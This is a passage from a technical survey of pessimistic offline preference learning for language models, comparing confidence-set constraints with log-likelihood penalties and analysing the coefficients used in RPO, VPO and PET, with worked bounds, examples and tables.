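FREEHAND's theorem does not cover the penalized version in the appendix, and Zhan and colleagues prove nothing about the policy that version produces. They support it by citing good results from another offline method that similarly replaced a constraint with a penalty. Liu and colleagues note that the number of comparisons the penalized version needs was unknown.

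Their own theorem largely fills the gap. It assumes that r* is in the class and that rewards lie between 0 and R. Write K = (1 + e^R)², and let M now be a covering number of the reward class at a resolution of order 1/N. The theorem prescribes

η = √(24·log(M/δ)/N) / K and β = 1/√N,

where η multiplies the relative value and β weights the KL term on the policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is then at most

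K(C² + 1)·√(6·log(M/δ)) / (4√N) + KL/√N,

where KL is the divergence of the target policy from the reference model. (The end of the proof prints η without the division by K, but the theorem's own statement includes it, and the bound requires it.) With β = 0, the objective becomes the one in Zhan and colleagues' appendix, and the same proof works with the last term removed. It still assumes an exact solution of the max–min problem, which gradient steps on a neural network don't ensure.

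Converting with λ = 1/(ηN) gives

λ = K / √(24·N·log(M/δ)).

The prescribed coefficient therefore shrinks like 1/√N, as the matching coefficient for a fixed radius does.

The proof also gives a radius, ζ = 3·log(M/δ), which bounds the excess loss of r* from above with high probability. In terms of ζ, the prescribed coefficient is (K/2)/√(2ζN). The formula for linear rewards, s/√(2ζN), gives this as the matching coefficient of a policy with s = K/2. The value of K/2 is about 6.9 for R = 1 and 11,000 for R = 5.

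Most policies of interest are much closer to the data than that when R is large. For a policy with s = 1, the implied radius is about ζ/48 at R = 1 and about ζ divided by 125 million at R = 5. With the smaller radius, the worst-case reward is nearly identical to the best-fit reward except in directions the data leave undetermined. The prescribed coefficient, like the radii that come from proofs, is a poor guide to choosing a value to use.

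### Where the square of C comes from

The proof for the penalty resembles FREEHAND's, but no confidence set limits the reward. Leave out the KL term. The trained policy's penalized score is at most its true relative value plus λΛ(r*), because r* is one of the rewards available to the minimizer. Its score is also at least the target's. The shortfall is therefore at most

the maximum over r of [V(π, r*) − V(π, r) − λ(Λ(r) − Λ(r*))].

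Two inequalities simplify this. By the definition of C, the difference in value is at most C·z(r). A concentration argument shows that, for all rewards at once,

Λ(r) − Λ(r*) ≥ 2N·z(r)²/K² − ζ.

Substituting both leaves a problem in the single number z:

shortfall ≤ λζ + the maximum over z of [Cz − (2λN/K²)z²].

The bracket is largest at z = CK²/(4λN), where it equals C²K²/(8λN). Under the constraint, the radius caps z at the same value for every policy, and multiplying that cap by C gives a term linear in C. Under the penalty, the minimizing reward can move further from the truth when doing so lowers the target's value more. Its z is therefore proportional to C, and multiplying by C gives the square. The same mechanism produced a term proportional to s² for linear rewards.

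### The cost of setting the coefficient in advance

For a general coefficient, the argument gives

shortfall ≤ λζ + C²K²/(8λN).

The first term grows with λ because a high price keeps the reward close to the best fit, including its overfit to noise. The second grows as λ falls because a low price allows rewards that are needlessly harsh on the target. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

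λ = CK/√(8ζN),

where the bound is CK√(ζ/(2N)). With this choice, the penalized guarantee is linear in C too.

Liu and colleagues prescribe this coefficient with C set to 1. For any other C, their bound is (C + 1/C)/2 times the best one, apart from the KL term. This factor is 1.25 at C = 2 and 5.05 at C = 10. More generally, a coefficient designed for coverage C₀ increases the bound by a factor of (C/C₀ + C₀/C)/2, so a guess within a factor of two of C adds at most 25%.

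A good guess is hard to make because C depends on both the unknown r* and the policy one hopes to match. A λ that suits a well-covered policy will therefore not suit one that the data cover poorly.

To compare the constraint on equal terms, one can put its radius ζ into the same concentration inequality. Every reward in the set then has z ≤ K√(ζ/N), and the shortfall is at most CK√(ζ/N). In units of K√(ζ/(2N)), and without the KL term, the bounds are:

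| Coverage C | Penalty, prescribed λ | Penalty, λ tuned to C | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 50.5 | 10 | 14.1 |

The tuned penalty has the lowest bound, smaller than the constraint's by a factor of √2, but tuning it requires knowing C. The prescribed penalty has a lower bound than the constraint only when C is between about 0.41 and 2.41.

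The error bounds shrink like 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so a bound that is k times larger needs k² times as many comparisons to reach the same value. For a class of a thousand rewards with R = 1, δ = 0.05 and C = 10, the largest possible shortfall is 1, so a bound is informative only when it is below 1. The tuned penalty's bound falls below 1 at about 284,000 comparisons, the constraint's at about 568,000, and the prescribed penalty's at about 7.2 million.

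### Do the bounds show that the penalty is worse?

The published guarantees do not show whether the constraint or the penalty performs better, because each is an upper bound and the real shortfall may be far smaller. Their constants are not comparable either. Zhan and colleagues leave theirs unspecified. When R = 5, their κ is about 150, while the corresponding K in the penalty's guarantee is about 22,300. K is larger because it relies on a cruder estimate of the logistic curve's slope, not because of the penalty.

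One step in the penalized proof also uses a constant that is too large. It relies on the squared Hellinger distance between two sets of preference probabilities being at least the squared total variation distance, but under the paper's definitions it can be only about half as large. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.0051 and the squared total variation distance is 0.0100. Correcting this changes the constants in the table but not how the bounds grow with C or N.

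The square itself is not just an artefact of the proof, as the linear formula shows. Return to the example with N = 1,000, a radius of 2 and λ = 0.0158, the coefficient matched to a policy with s = 1. Suppose the best fit happens to equal r*, and the optimizer can mix a target policy with the baseline. The constraint rejects the target only if its relative value is below s√(2ζ/N), so that is the most it can lose. The penalty gives the target only a partial share when its value is below s²/(λN), and the loss is greatest at half that value, where the mixture is even. The largest possible losses are:

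| Target's s | Constraint | Penalty, λ = 0.0158 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.58 |

The fixed coefficient loses less than the constraint when s is below 4 and more when s is above 4. These figures leave out estimation noise and depend on the quadratic approximation holding over the whole range. They include only the part of the shortfall caused by excessive caution.

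The penalty can also be not cautious enough when the target is the baseline. With C = 0, its bound still allows a shortfall of up to λΛ(r*). Suppose a won 60 of 100 comparisons by luck and its true gap over b is −0.05. The excess loss of r* is then 2.54. A confidence set of radius 3 contains r*, and the constrained policy stays at the baseline, which always answers b. A penalty with λ = 0.2 selects the policy that always answers a. This policy is worse than the baseline by 0.05, and the bound allows a shortfall of up to 0.51.

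### Removing C from the penalized guarantee

For a convex class, FREEHAND's bound, with C to the first power, also applies to a policy trained to the optimum with the coefficient λ* from the equivalence result, but λ* is not known before training.

Treating λ as a variable works without knowledge of C, even for a nonconvex class. Let the policy and the coefficient jointly maximize G(π, λ) − λζ, where G is the penalized minimum over rewards, and call the result (π̂, λ̂). If ζ is at least Λ(r*), then for every target π and every λ

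V(π̂, r*) ≥ W(π̂, ζ) ≥ G(π̂, λ̂) − λ̂ζ ≥ G(π, λ) − λζ.

The first inequality holds because r* is in the confidence set, the second is weak duality, and the third holds because (π̂, λ̂) is the joint maximum. Applying the coverage and concentration inequalities to the last expression bounds the shortfall by

2λζ + C²K²/(8λN).

This holds for every λ simultaneously, including the one best suited to the target's C. The bound at that λ is CK√(ζ/N), the same as the constraint's. In the example with three rewards, this procedure selected policy Q, while the constraint selected P. The guarantee allows this difference because it only limits how far either policy can fall short of the target.

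This procedure needs ζ, but the formula for the best fixed λ contains ζ as well as C.

### Earlier results in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from recorded actions and observed rewards, used both the constraint and the penalty before preference learning did. Its learner must estimate long-run value, and an estimate is usually tested by its Bellman error, the difference between the value assigned to an action and the immediate reward plus the value assigned to what follows. In 2021, Xie, Cheng and colleagues introduced Bellman-consistent pessimism, which evaluates a policy by the lowest value at the starting state among value functions with small Bellman error. They studied one version that limits the error and another that penalizes it.

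Their measure of coverage appears again in *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It is the largest ratio of the mean squared Bellman error on the target policy's actions to that on the recorded actions. Because it is a ratio of squares, it corresponds to C² in the notation for rewards.

Roughly the same trade-off applies here. If the average loss can be estimated to within a_N, a penalty of weight w gives an error bound with one term proportional to w·a_N and another proportional to C²/w. The best weight makes their sum proportional to C√a_N. The bound is therefore of order 1/√N if a_N is of order 1/N, but only N^(−1/4) if a_N is of order 1/√N. Halving the bound takes four times as much data in the first case and sixteen times in the second. The precision of the loss estimate can therefore matter more than the choice between a constraint and a penalty.

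Rates of both kinds occur in the literature, though not always for this reason. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) improves a 2023 result for soft Q-learning by Uehara, Kallus and colleagues, reducing the number of samples needed for an error of ε from order 1/ε⁴ to order 1/ε². Liu, Snyder and Wei attribute the improvement to a new way of comparing the performance of two policies. The regularization in this result penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy, as the KL term above does, so the improvement does not show that a penalty on misfit now matches the rate of a constraint.

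The general method uses a confidence set and a penalty together. An adversary chooses a model of the environment from the set to make the policy look bad, but incurs a penalty of γ for each unit by which the model disagrees with the value functions still under consideration. The policy's shortfall is at most the value of this game plus γ times an estimation error. Raising γ lowers the first term and raises the second, so the choice of γ again has to balance the two.

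Liu, Snyder and Wei also prove that learning can require a very large number of samples even when the confidence set is small. In their example, the learner knows that the optimal value function is one of four, and the data cover the optimal policy well. Learning is still difficult because the best first action depends on which group of states it leads to, and all four functions give those states the same value. This difficulty doesn't arise for single responses to prompts drawn from a known distribution, where a reward function determines the relative value of every policy.

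Penalties were widely used in practice before this theory covered them. Conservative Q-learning, a popular method from 2020, trains a pessimistic value function without building a confidence set. According to Liu, Snyder and Wei, their analysis of this method is the first to allow general function classes, and earlier ones applied only to problems small enough to list every state and action.

### Other ways to avoid a confidence set

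A second algorithm from Zhan and colleagues, FREEHAND-action, has neither a radius nor a penalty coefficient. Annotators compare individual actions in the same state, and the algorithm takes the action with the highest fitted advantage. Instead of pessimism, its guarantee relies on the assumption that near-ties between the best action and another are rare. If the best action always leads by a fixed margin, the error shrinks like 1/N, faster than the usual 1/√N.

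The data must then cover both the best action and the alternatives in the states that the optimal policy visits. In the example with responses a, b and c, nobody compared c, so the required coverage coefficient is infinite and the theorem does not protect against a fitted reward that ranks c highest. With pessimism, the data need to cover only the policy to be matched.

*OPRIDE* uses a confidence set in its theory and a different safeguard in its implementation. The confidence set contains every return function whose return differences on the compared pairs are close enough to the best fit's, measured by total squared difference. The practical algorithm trains several reward and value models on resampled data. Where their value estimates disagree most within a batch, it lowers the discount factor, so future rewards count for less. Yang and colleagues set the reduced discount factor and the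 share of each batch that receives it, and neither setting converts into a radius or a coefficient on log-likelihood.

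## Coefficients used on language models

The theorems' formulas for the coefficient contain a bound on the reward, the size of the reward class and sometimes the coverage of an unknown policy. Nobody can compute these for a neural network, so people who train language models with a penalty choose the coefficient in other ways. Three groups chose it without starting from a radius: one selected it on held-out data, another tried several values, and the third used a value from a different method.

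### Regularized Preference Optimization

Liu and colleagues turn their penalized max–min problem into a loss that trains the policy directly. They first exchange the maximum and the minimum, so that the policy responds to a known reward. The policy with the highest expected reward, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π_ref, then has a closed form:

π(y given x) is proportional to π_ref(y given x)·e^(r(x, y)/β).

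Read in the other direction, this means that any policy is optimal for the reward β·log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt that cancels in every comparison. Substituting this reward leaves a loss in the policy alone:

DPO loss + ηβ·(average of −log π over the baseline's responses).

The DPO loss is the average preference loss of the policy's own reward, and the second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. Liu and colleagues call the combination Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. Setting η to zero gives plain DPO, which corresponds to an infinite λ.

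Swapping the max and min requires the reward class to be compact and "convex-like". Convex-like means that for any two rewards and any weighting, the class contains a single reward whose penalized objective is no higher than the weighted average of theirs for every policy. Under this assumption, the policy that minimizes the RPO loss also solves the original max–min problem and has the same guarantee.

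In the earlier example where DPO could produce c half the time, RPO always produces the preferred response, a, for any positive η.

Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with about 7 billion parameters. One started from a version of Mistral-7B and used UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 prompts. The other started from a version of Gemma-7B and used a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. They chose η = 0.005 for both by comparing the loss on held-out data, which they did not reuse for evaluation. They describe this choice twice but don't list the other values they tried.

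The weight of the fine-tuning loss depends on whether 0.005 is η or the whole product ηβ. The main text and the appendix on training both give 0.005 as the value of η. In the appendix's table of remaining settings, a row labelled "eta" contains 0.01 for the larger dataset and 0.05 for the smaller. These are probably the values of β, which the table otherwise lacks. If so, and if 0.005 is η, the weight was only 0.00005 for the larger dataset and 0.00025 for the smaller. If the code instead used 0.005 as the whole weight, η was 0.5 for the larger dataset and 0.1 for the smaller.

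The theorem behind the method makes η proportional to 1/√N, so η should be about 2.9 times as large for the smaller dataset. The selected values were equal or, on the second reading, the smaller dataset's η was one-fifth of the larger dataset's. This is weak evidence against the scaling, because the two series also differed in model, β and number of training epochs, and a search over powers of ten could miss a factor of 2.9. The theorem gives even less guidance on the actual value of η, which depends heavily on the range of the rewards. For 60,000 comparisons, a thousand candidate rewards and δ = 0.05, the prescribed η is 0.0046 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and about 0.000003 if they lie between 0 and 5.

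With GPT-4 as the judge, RPO's win rate over DPO was 56.0% to 44.0% in the UltraFeedback series and 54.0% to 46.0% in the other, on 150 examples each. Without ties, the standard error of each win rate is about 4 points, so neither result alone is clearly different from an even split. RPO also scored higher on the benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, RPO had a length-controlled win rate of 23.3% against DPO's 21.2% in the first series, and 15.5% against 15.4% in the second.

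RPO also kept the log-probability of the preferred responses higher during training than DPO did. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of less overoptimization, but the added term directly rewards a higher log-probability, so RPO would probably have had this effect even if the theory of pessimism were wrong.

### The KL coefficient also changes the implied radius

Because the KL term helps determine which policy training ends at, it also affects the implied radius there.

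Take the example in which a beat b in 60 of 100 comparisons. Suppose the reference model gives the two responses equal probability and the baseline is the preferred responses, 60% a and 40% b. With η = 0.1, the penalty coefficient λ is 0.1 throughout. Minimizing the RPO loss for different values of β gives:

| β | Final probability of a | Final reward gap | Implied radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.41 | 0 |
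| 0.5 | 68% | 0.37 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.24 | 0.33 |

At β = 1 the trained policy coincides with the baseline, so no reward can lower its relative value and the minimizer keeps the best-fitting reward. With a smaller β the policy moves further from the baseline, and the minimizer gains more from shrinking the gap in value between them. Lowering β to let the model learn faster therefore also makes the method more pessimistic. The effect is stronger in code that treats ηβ as a single setting, because halving β while that setting stays fixed doubles η and halves λ.

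### Value-incentivized preference optimization

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, arrive at nearly the same loss from a different starting point. Their method, VPO, fits a reward by maximum likelihood but adds a charge for rewards under which some policy could do very well:

minimize over r: summed preference loss + α·J*(r),

where J*(r) is the highest expected reward, minus β times the KL divergence, that any policy achieves under r. To remove the arbitrary constant, they require the reward to average zero under a "calibration" distribution, which plays the part of the baseline. Because the loss is a sum, α corresponds to 1/λ. In the notation of RPO, α = ηN.

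The guarantee applies to linear rewards and uses α = √N, so λ = 1/√N. For a fixed policy, the linear-reward formula then gives an implied radius of s²/2 at every sample size.

A step in their proof bounds the excess loss of the final reward, which is the implied radius at the final policy. Let B bound the length of the parameter vector, and let k be the length of the policy's feature difference without the curvature weights. At α = √N, the bound is (3 + e^B)k² + 2Bk, or about 7.7 for B = 1 and k = 1. The linear-reward formula gives about 2 for the same values if the compared responses are nearly equally likely to be preferred.

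The final error bound also contains k² for the trained policy. FREEHAND requires the data to cover only the policy it is meant to match, but this bound requires the data to cover the trained policy as well. If the trained policy relies on an untested feature, k² can grow in proportion to N, and the bound becomes useless.

#### Which constrained problem does the penalty solve?

Cen and colleagues write their penalized problem as a worst case over a confidence set whose radius depends on both α and the policy. This radius is the implied radius under another name. They state that maximizing the worst-case value gives the same policy as the penalized problem.

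The penalized score and the worst-case value can favor different policies, because only the penalized score includes a term for lost log-likelihood, and this term varies from policy to policy. In the earlier linear example with policies A and B and N = 1,000, setting λ = 0.03 gives penalized scores of 0.283 for A and 0.350 for B, so the penalty selects B. Under the rewards that the penalty selected for each policy, A is worth 0.267 and B is worth 0.200, so the policy-dependent worst case selects A.

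The equivalence does hold if the radius is the same for every policy and equals the implied radius at the end of training. Cen and colleagues prove that their final reward r̃ and policy π̃ form a saddle point, meaning that r̃ is the worst reward for π̃ at the given coefficient and π̃ is the best policy for r̃. All values here include the KL term. By Everett's theorem, r̃ is also a worst-case reward for π̃ in the confidence set of radius Λ(r̃). Any other policy's worst case over that set is no higher than its value under r̃, which is no higher than π̃'s value under r̃. So π̃ solves the constrained problem of radius Λ(r̃), and the KL term makes it the only solution on the prompts that occur.

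Someone who trains with a penalty and reaches a saddle point has therefore solved a constrained problem, and can identify it by measuring the excess loss afterwards.

#### The values tried

For their offline test on language models, Cen and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired the correct answer to each of 1,119 training questions with three wrong ones, which made 3,357 comparisons. They tried α from 0.01 to 10 but reported results only for α = 1. Their theorem's value, √3,357, is about 58, well above the range they searched.

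On Llama-2 chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and on Flan-T5-XL, DPO's accuracy declined as training continued, while VPO's held up over 3,000 steps. This shows that a penalty can prevent late deterioration, but measuring how sensitive the effect is to α would require results at other values.

The VPO paper compares values of α on small synthetic problems. It uses α = 1 and 10 in a problem with ten responses, and 1/√N and 10/√N in one with linear rewards, averaging over 50 runs. VPO had a smaller error than maximum likelihood in both problems. The values in the second problem also suggest that the code averages the preference loss over the N samples. Dividing the loss by N divides the matching α by N too, and only then does the theorem's √N become 1/√N.

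The only comparison of coefficients on language models comes from the online version, which collects new preferences as it trains. This version reverses the sign of the penalty to encourage exploration, and α shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. Starting values of 0.01 and 0.1 gave almost the same result against online DPO on summaries, winning 44.7% and 45.0% of comparisons respectively and losing about 41%. These runs tested optimism, so they don't show how a pessimistic run would respond to a tenfold change in α.

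### Pessimistic fine-tuning of the reward model

RPO and VPO need the KL term to obtain their closed form. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep a separate reward model and drop the KL term. Their method, PET, solves

min over r of max over π of [V(π, r) + b·(preference loss of r)],

where b stands for the coefficient that they call β. Their policies are all of one kind, known as best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from a base model and return the one with the highest reward. For any given reward, sampling with that reward is the best such policy, so the inner maximization requires no training. Each step of PET draws responses, picks the winners, and adjusts the reward model to lower the winners' scores relative to the reference responses while still fitting the comparisons.

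Their guarantee is that of Liu and colleagues without the KL term, and it compares the result only with other best-of-n policies. It describes the solution of the min–max problem, so some condition has to justify the exchange with the max–min problem. Liu and colleagues use convexity on the policy side, but the set of best-of-n policies isn't convex. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the base model and n = 2, the one with the higher reward is returned with probability 3/4, or 1/2 if the rewards tie, so no reward produces a probability of 0.6. The theorem as stated adds no condition to replace convexity.

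Xu and colleagues set 1/b = 0.1, citing the setup of the original DPO work. However, DPO's coefficient weights the KL divergence of the policy, and DPO has no coefficient on lost log-likelihood. The value may still work well, but its success in DPO is no reason to expect it to.

They trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with n = 64 during PET. A larger language model judged each summary against one written by a person. With best-of-64 sampling, the pessimistic reward raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The results with PPO are more striking:

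| Reward used by PPO | KL term in PPO | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Best fit | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL term, PPO exploited the ordinary reward model so badly that its summaries almost always lost. This did not happen with the pessimistic model. Xu and colleagues conclude that KL regularization is unnecessary with such a reward and can exclude good policies. The table supports the first claim for this task. But the practical gain on summaries is small, since the best pessimistic result is only 0.6 points higher than the ordinary one with a KL term. The gain was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where 98.3% of the pessimistic method's continuations were positive, compared with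 91.8% for PPO with the KL term and 95.0% for DPO.

The pessimistic reward was trained against a best-of-64 policy, not the policy that PPO later produced. Best-of-64 sampling can make no response more than 64 times as likely as the base model does, so its KL divergence from the base model is at most log 64, or about 4.2. With the reward frozen, PPO then moved to a divergence of 114 from the reference model. For such a distant policy, another reward with the same excess loss might be far worse. The frozen reward was good enough in this experiment, but a lower bound computed for the best-of-64 policy does not carry over to the PPO policy.

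Xu and colleagues also ran RPO from its published code. It did worse than DPO on both tasks, with 34.0% against 38.8% on summaries and 93.5% against 95.0% on reviews. The models, data and judge differed from those in the original RPO tests. One possible reason for the reversal is that a coefficient selected for 7-billion-parameter chat models was wrong for this setting, since the same coefficient does not give the same radius in both settings.

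### A radius in the theory and a different regularizer in training

Some coefficients in this literature do not correspond to a radius. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studies simulated robots instead of language models. Its theory uses a confidence set of radius ζ, as FREEHAND does, but its training procedure does not search for a worst-case reward. The procedure fits several reward models in the ordinary way, rescales each one's outputs, averages them, and uses the average to label a larger dataset.

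The caution comes from the policy's loss, which is an imitation term minus a coefficient times the estimated value of the policy's actions. The coefficient rises linearly from zero, so the policy first learns to copy recorded behaviour that scored well and later learns to choose actions with higher estimated values. On nine locomotion datasets, the method averaged 82.9 points on a normalized scale, compared with 79.6 with a constant coefficient.

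The labelling reward doesn't depend on the policy, so the coefficient has no implied radius. The excess loss of the rescaled reward can still be computed, but it would mostly reflect the rescaling. In the 60-out-of-100 example, doubling the best-fitting gap lowers the log-likelihood by 1.91, nearly the full 95% radius, without any pessimism. Tu and colleagues leave the joint optimization of reward and policy to future work.

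### What radius did these coefficients imply?

The linear-reward formula s²/(2λ²N) gives a rough answer for the three methods that penalize lost log-likelihood. The table applies it under each reading of the coefficients. PET does not report the number of comparisons alongside its coefficient, so its rows assume 60,000 for illustration.

| Method and reading | λ | Implied radius |
|---|---|---|
| RPO, N = 60,000, 0.005 is η | 0.0033 | 0.75s² |
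| RPO, N = 60,000, 0.005 is ηβ | 0.000033 | 7,500s² |
| RPO, N = 7,000, 0.005 is η | 0.029 | 0.09s² |
| RPO, N = 7,000, 0.005 is ηβ | 0.0014 | 35s² |
| VPO, N = 3,357, summed loss | 1 | 0.00015s² |
| VPO, N = 3,357, averaged loss | 0.0003 | 1,700s² |
| PET, N = 60,000, summed loss | 10 | 0.00000008s² |
| PET, N = 60,000, averaged loss | 0.00017 | 300s² |

Both VPO and PET define the preference loss as a sum. PET's loss may again actually be an average, because the coefficient in its theorem is exactly the reciprocal of η in Liu and colleagues' paper, which uses an average. Using a sum instead of an average changes the implied radius by a factor of N², which is 11 million for VPO's dataset.

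These numbers cannot replace a measurement, because nobody has reported s for these models, the features change during training, and the largest radii are far outside the range where the quadratic approximation works. They do show that a coefficient of 0.1 or 1 is meaningless without the dataset size and the exact definition of the loss.

### Measuring the implied radius

A reader with access to the models could compute the implied radius directly as

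N × (average preference loss of the final reward − lowest average preference loss in the class).

For RPO, the preference loss of the final reward is the DPO part of the training loss. Training with η = 0 and the same β gives an estimate of the lowest loss. Liu and colleagues trained both models, so computing both losses would only require running each model once over the training comparisons. For PET, the two rewards to compare are the pessimistic model and the ordinary model its training started from.

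Several details affect the result:

- The comparisons must be the ones used for training, because the radius limits the loss on those data. A difference in held-out loss measures how well the rewards generalize.
- The average loss needs many decimal places. With 60,000 comparisons, a difference of 0.001 is already 60 units of log-likelihood, so knowing the radius to within one unit requires the average to within about 0.000017.
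- The policy must stay fixed while the reward converges. Otherwise the measured excess loss belongs to a reward that is not yet the minimizer for any coefficient.
- The ordinary fit may not have reached the lowest loss. The measurement then comes out too small, or even negative if the penalized run happened to fit better.

The last problem is the hardest for a large network. With one comparison per prompt, the network can eventually memorize the labels and drive its loss towards zero. If annotators choose the better response 75% of the time, the true reward has an average loss of about 0.56, so over 60,000 comparisons its total loss exceeds that of a memorizing fit by roughly 34,000. Stopping after one epoch gives a much higher "lowest loss" and a much smaller radius for the same reward. A radius therefore has to be reported with the training budget of the fit it was measured against. VPO's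 data cause a similar problem even without memorization, because the correct answer wins every comparison and so no finite reward gap fits best.

None of the four papers gives an implied radius among its main results. Cen and colleagues come closest with the bound in their proof. The others report win rates, log-probabilities, KL divergences or task scores, none of which determines the excess loss. For example, the log-probability of the preferred responses can rise while the gap to the rejected ones stays the same.

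Their experiments compare pessimistic methods with DPO, with PPO on an ordinary reward, or with other regularizers. None compares a penalty with a constraint of matched radius. The experiments can show that a particular coefficient did better than no pessimism, but in RPO and VPO the added term also trains the model to imitate good answers, which could account for part of the gain.

A matched comparison would have to measure the excess loss at the end of a penalized run, then train a second policy with that value as the confidence-set radius. If both runs reached a saddle point, they would have the same policy because of the KL term. Any difference between the finished models would therefore mean that at least one run had not reached a saddle point, either because of the shape of the network's reward class or because the optimizer stopped before reaching it.

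## A training run with a fixed or an adjusted coefficient

An implied radius measured at the end of training describes only the final policy. If λ stays fixed, the radius changes during training because the minimizer's loss depends on how far the policy has moved from the baseline.

An example with linear rewards shows how large this drift can be. Suppose there are N = 1,000 comparisons and the designer sets λ = 0.0158, which matches a radius of 2 for a policy with s = 1. Here s is large when the policy differs from the baseline in ways that the comparisons rarely tested. Training starts at the baseline and gradually mixes in a target policy with s = 3, so s grows in proportion to the target's share.

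| Target's share | s | Implied radius at λ = 0.0158 | Standard errors deducted by the selected reward | λ that matches ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/9 | 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.0053 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.0158 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 0.0474 |

Near the baseline, the run is less pessimistic than the designer intended. With one free parameter, a confidence set of radius 0.22 would exclude the true reward about half the time, compared with about 5% of the time for a radius of 2. Far from the baseline, the run is too pessimistic because it evaluates the target under a reward six standard errors below the estimate.

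Both errors can affect where training ends. For example, two possible targets with s = 3 might have estimated relative values of 0.10 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.095. A constraint with ζ = 2 requires an advantage of two standard errors, so it keeps the baseline in the first case and adopts the target fully in the second. The fixed coefficient gives an 18% share to the first target, which leads the baseline by only about one standard error, and a 70% share to the second, which leads by more than four.

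### Drift and the quality of the final policy

Drift in the implied radius during training does no harm by itself. With λ = 0.0474, the implied radius is 0.025 at s = 1/3 and 0.22 at s = 1, and it reaches 2 only at the target. A run towards the second target is therefore under-cautious nearly all the way, but it ends at the same policy as the constrained run. The penalized objective is concave in the policy's probabilities, so an optimizer that reaches the maximum arrives at the same policy whatever path it takes.

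How the radius changes during training matters more if the designer stops training early, or if a neural network ends up at a local optimum that it would have avoided with a steadier radius. It also matters if intermediate policies generate the responses for new comparisons. A designer who picks the checkpoint with the best penalized score is comparing scores computed at different radii.

An unintended radius can also produce a better policy. The radius controls how much evidence a change of policy requires, and a lenient requirement sometimes allows a change that improves the policy. If the first target really is 0.10 better than the baseline, the fixed coefficient gains about 0.018 and the constraint gains nothing, but the fixed coefficient loses about the same amount if the target is 0.10 worse.

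### When the dataset grows

The implied radius s²/(2λ²N) also depends on the number of comparisons, N. Suppose s stays at 1 while the dataset grows. A constant λ on the summed loss makes the radius shrink as 1/N. Many implementations instead put a weight w on the average loss, which corresponds to λ = w/N, so a constant w makes the radius grow in proportion to N.

| Comparisons N | Radius with λ fixed at 0.0158 | Radius with w fixed at 15.8 | λ needed for ζ = 2 | w needed for ζ = 2 |
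|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.0158 | 15.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 | 200 | 0.0016 | 158 |

To hold the radius constant, w must grow in proportion to √N. A designer who tunes w on a pilot dataset of 1,000 comparisons and keeps it for a full run with 100,000 would deduct 20 standard errors instead of two. A designer who did the same with λ would deduct only 0.2 standard errors.

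These figures apply when the new comparisons resemble the old ones. If annotators compare responses typical of the current policy, the data cover that policy better and s falls. If s falls by half, the matching coefficient does too.

Batch size can cause a similar mistake. If the code sums the loss over a batch of m comparisons, the weight on that sum should be λN/m. Doubling the batch size without changing the weight doubles λ, which cuts the implied radius to a quarter.

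### Adjusting the coefficient

A designer who wants a constant radius can adjust λ during training:

1. Fit the maximum-likelihood reward and record its log-likelihood.
2. With the policy and λ held fixed, find the reward that minimizes V(π, r) + λΛ(r).
3. Measure that reward's excess loss.
4. Raise λ if the excess loss is above ζ, and lower it if it is below.
5. Update the policy to do better under that reward, then return to step 2.

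The simplest version of step 4 adds α(Λ(r) − ζ) to λ, where α is a step size, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative. In a convex class, the policy and λ jointly maximize a lower bound whose slope with respect to λ is Λ(r) − ζ, so the update is a gradient ascent step in λ on that bound.

A single value of α rarely suits a whole training run. For linear rewards and a fixed policy, the additive update converges from a nearby starting point only if α is below λ/ζ. At ζ = 2, this upper bound is 0.0026 for s = 1/3 and 0.024 for s = 3.

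Multiplying λ by √(Λ(r)/ζ) removes the need to choose α. When the loss is quadratic, this update gives the matching coefficient in one step. It also works well in the example where a won 60 of 100 comparisons. For the always-a policy and a target radius of 1.92, the exact coefficient is 0.102. One update gives 0.103 from either λ = 0.2, where the implied radius is 0.51, or λ = 0.05, where it is 8.11.

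The multiplicative rule needs a lower limit on λ because the matching coefficient approaches zero near the baseline. If the policy then moved quickly, there would be almost no penalty for lost likelihood. For example, the coefficient that matches s = 0.01 is a hundred times too small at s = 1, where the quadratic formula gives an implied radius of 20,000. Smaller policy steps also help. The radius stays no more than 25% above its target if s grows by at most 12% between adjustments.

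For a linear reward on frozen features, AdvPO's closed-form multiplier makes this search unnecessary.

### Measuring the excess loss

Steps 1 and 3 are harder than they look. If the recorded best fit falls 5 units short of the true maximum, a nominal radius of 2 is actually 7. If the measured loss turns negative, the algorithm keeps lowering λ. A designer can guard against this by continuing to train a separate copy of the reward on likelihood alone and updating the recorded best fit whenever any reward fits better.

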